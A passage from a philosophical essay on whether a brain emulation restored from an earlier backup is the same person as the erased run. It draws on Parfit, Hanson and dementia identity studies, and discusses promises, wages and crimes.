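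Parfit (1973) explains this by comparing being the same person to being a relative. In one sense, everyone is either your relative or not, and a remote cousin is as much a relative as a parent. But some relatives are closer than others. Similarly, he argues, being the same person may sound like a yes-or-no matter but consist of relations that come in degrees.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* includes a case that helps in judging how close the restored emulation is to the one that lived through March. A dying man has a replica that split from him forty years ago and has lived its own life since. Parfit thinks dying while this replica lives on is better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival. If the split was ten minutes ago, he thinks it is about as good as surviving. He doesn't say where a month would fall, though a month is far closer to ten minutes than to forty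 years. The man and his replica have also both changed since they split, whereas after a rollback only the emulation that lived through March has changed.

Counting days is a crude measure, however, because Parfit also cares about intentions, affections and character, which may change more in one afternoon than in three uneventful weeks. If the emulation fell in love or gave up its religion in March, the two emulations would differ more than the length of the month suggests.

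Some changes are also worth undoing. Parfit imagines a hypnotist removing his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction, along with all his memories of a wretched life. He thinks the improvement would more than make up for being much less connected to the resulting man. An emulation that had become addicted or bitter in March might welcome a rollback for the same reason. Schwitzgebel describes a harder case, in which the restored Shriya sinks into unrelenting depression and ends her life so that a third Shriya can start again from an earlier save. He asks whether this is suicide, and on the degree view it may be a little like both suicide and a drastic cure.

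The degree view predicts that an emulation's feelings about an erased period would grow stronger with the period's length and importance. The emulation might barely mind losing an hour, be sad and irritated about losing a month, and feel something close to grief about losing a decade.

### Would emulations care?

According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson predicts that many emulations will have "unusually blase attitudes toward copy-deletion". The reviewer explains that if a thousand other copies of you exist, going to sleep and not waking up may feel like handing your work back to another version of yourself. The review also mentions Hanson's essay "Is Forgotten Party Death?", whose title fits the comparison with a forgotten night out that Shulman credits to him.

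The argument needs only some emulations to feel this way, and at least some will. They will tend to volunteer for short jobs that end with the copy's deletion. Employers would copy them in huge numbers, while those who objected would get less work. A survey that found nearly all working emulations untroubled might therefore only show which ones employers had chosen to copy.

The volunteers' situation is also easier to accept than our emulation's. They know in advance that the copy will end. Other copies are still running, and the job may take an hour. Our emulation had no other copy running in March, and the run that ended had lasted 30 days.

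### What makes someone seem like the same person?

Families of people with dementia often ask whether someone they love is still the same person. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly patients' spouses or partners, recruited through online support groups. The patients had frontotemporal dementia (76), Alzheimer's disease (114) or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (58), which mainly affects movement. Frontotemporal dementia often makes people dishonest, unkind or indifferent to social rules, while Alzheimer's disease is better known for memory loss.

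The participants rated how much the patient's symptoms and character had changed. They also answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how far the patient was still "the same person underneath", their average rating was 4.2 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia.

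Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each kind of change contributed with the others held constant. Changes in moral traits such as honesty and compassion had by far the strongest effect (a standardised coefficient of 0.73, where 0 means no effect). Language problems had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no detectable effect (−0.03).

The finding about memory is less secure than the finding about morality. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, about half the size of the estimate for moral change, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). A larger sample might have shown an effect. The same relative rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a hurt or exhausted spouse could have given low ratings on both.

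A smaller study of 35 people caring for a spouse with dementia had partly similar results. Lewis and Riley (2021), in *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced*, found that carers were more likely to feel they had lost the old relationship if their spouse behaved aggressively or disruptively, or needed a lot of help with daily life. Memory problems made no reliable difference, but the questions about memory did not form a consistent scale, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

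Nobody seems to have repeated the family survey. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, successfully replicated an earlier study by Strohminger and Nichols (2014), which asked people about imaginary cases. *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt at the 2014 study, although Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) set out to replicate the general result in their own experiments.

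*The Moral Self and Moral Duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) reports mixed results. Participants imagined a mad scientist who swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger. Some read that neither patient had changed mentally, others that both had lost all their memories, and others that both had lost their moral conscience. Participants then said which patient, if either, was their loved one. The table shows how many answered "neither".

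| What the operation did to the patients' minds | First experiment (290 people) | Second experiment (288 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18% | 26% |
| Loss of all memories | 32% | 31% |
| Loss of moral conscience | 40% | 33% |

In the first experiment, losing one's conscience did the most damage to identity. In the second, which was preregistered, the three groups did not reliably differ. Everett and colleagues could not explain why.

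Even a solid finding might not be about identity in the sense that matters here. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that when people say a man without a conscience is "not the same person," they mean that he is very unlike his old self. He is still the same individual, with the same debts and the same passport. Everett and colleagues also describe a study in Lithuanian, which has separate phrases for being the very same individual and being the same in kind. Speakers were more willing to say that someone who had lost his memories was the same person when the question used the first phrase.

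The objection limits what we can learn from these studies about a rollback. The March run and the restored emulation would be very similar, but so are twins, who are different people. Friends who judge by character would probably accept the restored emulation as the person they knew, since its honesty and kindness would be as they were on 1 March. Their acceptance would not settle whether March was part of the emulation's own past. Strohminger and Nichols caution that people may judge their own identity differently, perhaps giving more weight to competence. If the March run had mastered a new profession, the restored emulation might therefore feel its distance from that run more strongly than its friends did.

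### Promises, wages and crimes

Shriya promised in July to give lectures in China. The restored Shriya doesn't remember promising and dreads going. Schwitzgebel thinks perhaps she should go if the backup was five months old, maybe not if it was five years old, and presumably not if it restored her as a child.

Suppose our emulation promised on 20 March to give a speech at a friend's wedding in June. On the gap view, it has forgotten its own promise, so it has an excuse until somebody reminds it, and then it should write the speech. On the branch view, somebody else made the promise, though the emulation might still give the speech out of kindness, as a person might keep a promise made by a dead sister.

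Money makes it harder for the emulation to disown March altogether. Shriya's restored self keeps her possessions, and our emulation would probably want the wages it earned in March. If it takes them, it can hardly refuse to pay that month's bills. A defender of the branch view could reply that heirs also inherit property, minus the estate's debts, but nobody expects them to give the dead person's lectures. So an emulation that accepted the branch view could pay the bills and decline the speech without contradiction.

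Crimes raise the question of deterrence as well as identity. A reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's essay argues that the restored Shriya must be punished, because otherwise people could commit crimes and then arrange to be restored from an earlier backup. The argument works best when the criminal controls the backup. In our example the operator controls it, and could order the emulation to commit a fraud in March and then erase its memory of the fraud. Punishing the restored emulation would do little to deter the operator, who might restore it again.

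We don't know how much weight ordinary people would give to the missing memories. *The moral self and moral duties* leaves to future research whether people would hold someone less accountable for an old crime if he had lost his memory of it.

### Where the evidence from amnesia applies

Patients with amnesia have no reason to doubt that the lost time was theirs, even if they remember none of it. Any irritation, curiosity or embarrassment they feel is about their own lives. Their reactions can therefore help us predict the emulation's only if the gap view is right, or if the emulation believes it is. An operator who tells the emulation that most people get over a lost afternoon is assuming that March is part of that emulation's past.

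If the emulation accepts the branch view, a better comparison than amnesia might be a person who learns as an adult that they had an identical twin who has just died. That person may grieve, feel cheated of a relationship or feel almost nothing, and we can't learn which from studies of memory loss. The emulation would also have to cope with the fact that its twin's death and its own restart were parts of one decision.

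Patients lose anything from hours to decades, which seems to make the degree view easier to test, but they differ only in how much they have forgotten. None has returned to being the person they were before the lost period. GA may come closest, since seven years after his operation he still thought of himself as the age he had been then, and gave it as 18 or 19. But his body was seven years older, and he had grown somewhat used to his mother's death. An emulation saved at 19 and restored seven years later would be 19 in every respect that the saved state recorded.
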